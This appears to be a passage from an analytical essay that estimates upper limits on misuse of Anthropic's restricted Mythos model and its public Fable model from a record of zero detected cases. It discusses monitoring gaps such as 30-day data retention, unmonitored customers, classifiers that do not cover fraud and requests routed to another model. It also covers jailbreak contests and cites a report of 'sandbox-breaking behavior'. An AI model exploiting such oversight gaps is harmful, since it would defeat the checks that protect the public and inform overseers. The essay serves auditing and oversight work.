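If Bloomberg was right, the access limits failed on the first day. Anthropic had chosen its partners carefully, but the outsiders got access through a vendor, which may not have been a Glasswing partner. David Lindner, the security chief at the software company Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a leak was bound to happen because thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access. He also thought China must already have the model, though a leak to hobbyists is weak evidence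 of that.

The monitoring also looks poor. Anthropic either missed two weeks of regular use or noticed it and hadn't yet cut the group off. The company said it was investigating a report, which suggests that it missed the use. A classifier designed to detect attacks has little to flag when users aren't attempting any. A check for unfamiliar people or devices would have had a better chance of detecting the group.

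One miss is weak evidence of how often Anthropic would miss such a group, since even monitoring that catches 95% of intruders misses some. The September statement could still be accurate if Anthropic regards the group as unauthorised but not malicious.

### The calculation for Mythos

If 200 organisations had used Mythos by the end of August and none had misused it, the rule of three would put the 95% upper limit on the misuse rate at 3/200, or 1.5% of organisations. Anthropic expects hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers to need the most advanced tools for cyber defence. At that upper limit, 1,500 of every 100,000 organisations would have at least one misuser.

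The figure of 200 is approximate, because some of the 150 newcomers may have taken weeks to meet the security requirements. If only 100 of them had started by August, the limit would be 2%. Customers who reach Mythos through Claude Security hardly count as exposure, because they can't ask it to plan a break-in.

The next step is to correct for missed cases (s), delay (f) and selected users (r). The values below are assumptions, not measurements.

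A range of 0.3 to 0.9 seems reasonable for s. Anthropic had few organisations to watch, and since 9 June it has required all traffic on Mythos-class models to be kept for 30 days, even when customers use another company's cloud service. But it normally deletes the data after that, so if a hospital discovers in September that somebody broke in during June, Anthropic may have no record of what the model contributed.

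The range for f comes from the access dates. By the end of August, the first 50 organisations had used the model for just under five months and the newcomers for at most three months. If misuse takes a median of one month to become detectable, f is about 0.9. If it takes six months, f is about 0.3.

The value of r depends on who gets access next. If the next organisations are as carefully chosen as the first, r is about 1. If anyone can sign up, r might be 0.1 or 0.01.

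The table varies one factor at a time and holds the other two at their middle values (0.6 for s and f, 0.1 for r). With all three at those values, the limit is 42% of organisations.

| Factor | Assumed range | Upper limit at the best value | Upper limit at the worst value |
|---|---|---|---|
| s | 0.3 to 0.9 | 28% | 83% |
| f | 0.3 to 0.9 | 28% | 83% |
| r | 0.01 to 1 | 4.2% | No limit |

The limit depends mostly on r, partly because r has such a wide range. The range is wide because nobody outside Anthropic has much evidence about r. Even if the range were only 0.1 to 1, it would change the limit tenfold, compared with threefold for s or f.

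With all three factors at their best values, the limit is 1.9%, so the record provides some reassurance about admitting similar organisations. It provides almost none about giving an unrestricted Mythos to anyone who wants it. If s and f are both 0.6 and the first partners misuse the model less than about 1/24 as often as later users would, the record rules out nothing.

### If the outsiders count as a case

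With one case among 200 organisations, the upper limit before corrections is about 4.7/200, or 2.4%. With s and f at 0.6 and r at 1, the corrected limit is 6.6%, compared with 4.2% if there were no cases. An r near 1 makes sense here because vetting partners doesn't screen outsiders.

The case therefore raises the limit by a factor of about 1.6, much less than the uncertainty about r. But 200 is probably the wrong number to divide by. Only about 50 organisations had the model in April, and dividing by 50 would give a limit of about 9%. The vendor may not have been one of those 50, so a proper count would include every vendor and contractor whose systems could reach the model.

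It would be clearer to record malicious use and unauthorised access separately. Anthropic reported no known cases of malicious use of Mythos up to August, but there was apparently at least one case of unauthorised access, which began on the first day. A developer that reports only malicious use leaves out the better test of its access controls, since the people most likely to misuse a restricted model are the ones who weren't supposed to have it.

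### Fable's general release

Fable needs a separate calculation because anyone could use it, so r is 1, and because it had far more users. Three days after the launch, Anthropic described it as "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". That probably counts everyone who had access, so suppose 100 million people used it. Over nine weeks, f would be about 0.8 if misuse takes a median of one month to become detectable, and about 0.2 if it takes six months. With s at 0.3, a record with no cases would mean at most about 13 to 50 misusers among the 100 million.

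That more plausibly means that Anthropic found no serious hacking operation in which Fable itself was useful. It is hard to believe as a claim about everyone who tried, because Guru and colleagues studied 832 banned hacking accounts from a single year, and those were only the best-documented ones.

That is plausible because Fable passed a hacker's requests to Opus 4.8, which he could have used anyway, so he had little reason to choose Fable. The same design makes the record harder to interpret, because if someone asks Fable for help with a break-in and Opus answers, Anthropic might list the case under Opus. The hacking cases in the September report all involved Opus or smaller models, and a reader can't tell whether any began with a request to Fable.

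The new classifiers cover hacking, biology, chemistry and distillation, but not fraud such as fake invoices, so blocking wouldn't explain a lack of fraud. Fable has so many users that some must have tried to use it for scams. This is another reason to read the sentence in the report's introduction as describing the selected cases.

The stronger evidence about Fable comes from deliberate attacks. Anthropic ran a public contest in which outsiders spent over 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak and found none. Another outside tester tried harmful hacking requests, with and without 30 known jailbreak techniques, and Fable complied with none. However, the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a short test, and the Amazon researchers found their narrower method. These results show how Fable responds to determined attackers, which nine quiet weeks can't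 show if few such attackers tried.

Evidence about Fable 5 is also only partly relevant to its successors. In early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1, with blocks down about 60% for hacking and 40% for biology (Pogorelec, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*). Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before, which may be true because it had deliberately set the Fable 5 classifiers to block many harmless requests. But fewer blocks could also mean that more harmful requests get through, and Fable 5's record can't rule that out.

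The monitoring has changed too. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* says that some eligible customers can use the model without data retention until a new monitoring system is ready. An outsider should leave those customers out of n or give them a much lower s.

### What the restricted stage did teach

Glasswing produced a lot of evidence about what the model could do. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company and its first 50 or so partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity by 22 May. Several partners said they were finding flaws over ten times as fast as before. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in one version of the Firefox browser. By October the total had passed 129,000 verified flaws, according to 三村's *Anthropic、Cyber Verification Programを拡張* (2026), written for a Japanese security site, although that figure may include minor flaws.

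Repairs were much slower. Anthropic also used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and reuse. These were the results by 22 May:

| Step | Serious flaws in open-source software |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview estimated | 6,202 |
| People had checked | 1,752 |
| People confirmed as serious | 1,094 |
| Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers | 530 |
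| Maintainers had repaired | 75 |

(The 530 include some flaws that nobody had checked, because a few maintainers asked to see everything at once.)

Only 14% of the reported flaws had been fixed, partly because most of the reports were recent and maintainers normally have 90 days before a flaw becomes public. Anthropic also thinks it missed some unannounced repairs. But maintainers, many of them volunteers, were overloaded, and some asked the company to slow down. Serious flaws took two weeks to repair on average.

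Slow repairs are a reason to extend the restricted stage, but Anthropic launched Fable 18 days after publishing these figures. Fable's blocks on hacking presumably limited the danger, which would have been much greater if the company had released Mythos itself to everyone that day. In October, Anthropic (2026) announced a further programme to help defenders and acknowledged that Glasswing had not yet reduced the risk of cyberattacks enough.

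The restricted stage showed much less about safeguards. On 2 June, Anthropic wrote that it did not have safeguards strong enough for a general release and that, to its knowledge, no other developer did either. A week later it launched Fable and said its new safeguards were robust enough. The evidence came from thousands of hours of testing by government agencies, private companies and Anthropic's own staff in the weeks before the launch. Two months of good behaviour by Glasswing's partners could not have provided that evidence, because the classifiers were new.

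### What Anthropic would have to publish

An outsider could judge the September statement much better with these figures:

| Figure | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Organisations and people with access to each model, month by month, including vendors | It gives n, and shows how long each group had the model |
| The definition of malicious activity, and whether it includes blocked attempts | Without it, nobody knows what the count of zero refers to |
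| Flags that people reviewed, and how they cleared them | A reviewer may have dismissed a real case |
| Results of planted test cases, separately for each kind of misuse | They give s |
| The share of use that Anthropic could not read or did not keep | That use should not count as monitored |
| Time from first access to detection in past cases | It gives f |
| Misuse rates among vetted and ordinary organisations on the same older model | They give a rough r |
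| What the April investigation found, including when Anthropic first noticed the outsiders | It tests the access limits and the monitoring |
| For Fable, flagged requests that Opus answered, and any misuse that followed | It shows whether cases moved from one model to the other |

Anthropic could keep a few of these private. Attackers would like to know which kinds of misuse the monitoring tends to miss, so the company could show those results to an independent auditor and publish only a range. Most of the others wouldn't help a criminal much.

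Comparing vetted organisations with ordinary ones would narrow the estimate most, and Anthropic probably already has some of the data. For about six months before it opened Mythos to applicants, its Cyber Verification Program had given vetted security teams looser safeguards on Opus and Sonnet, while ordinary customers used the same models. Because the two groups had different safeguards, the company should compare attempts rather than successful misuse, and check that it monitored both groups equally well. If vetted organisations made a third as many attempts as ordinary ones, r would be about 0.3, and with s and f at 0.6 the limit for Mythos would be about 14%.
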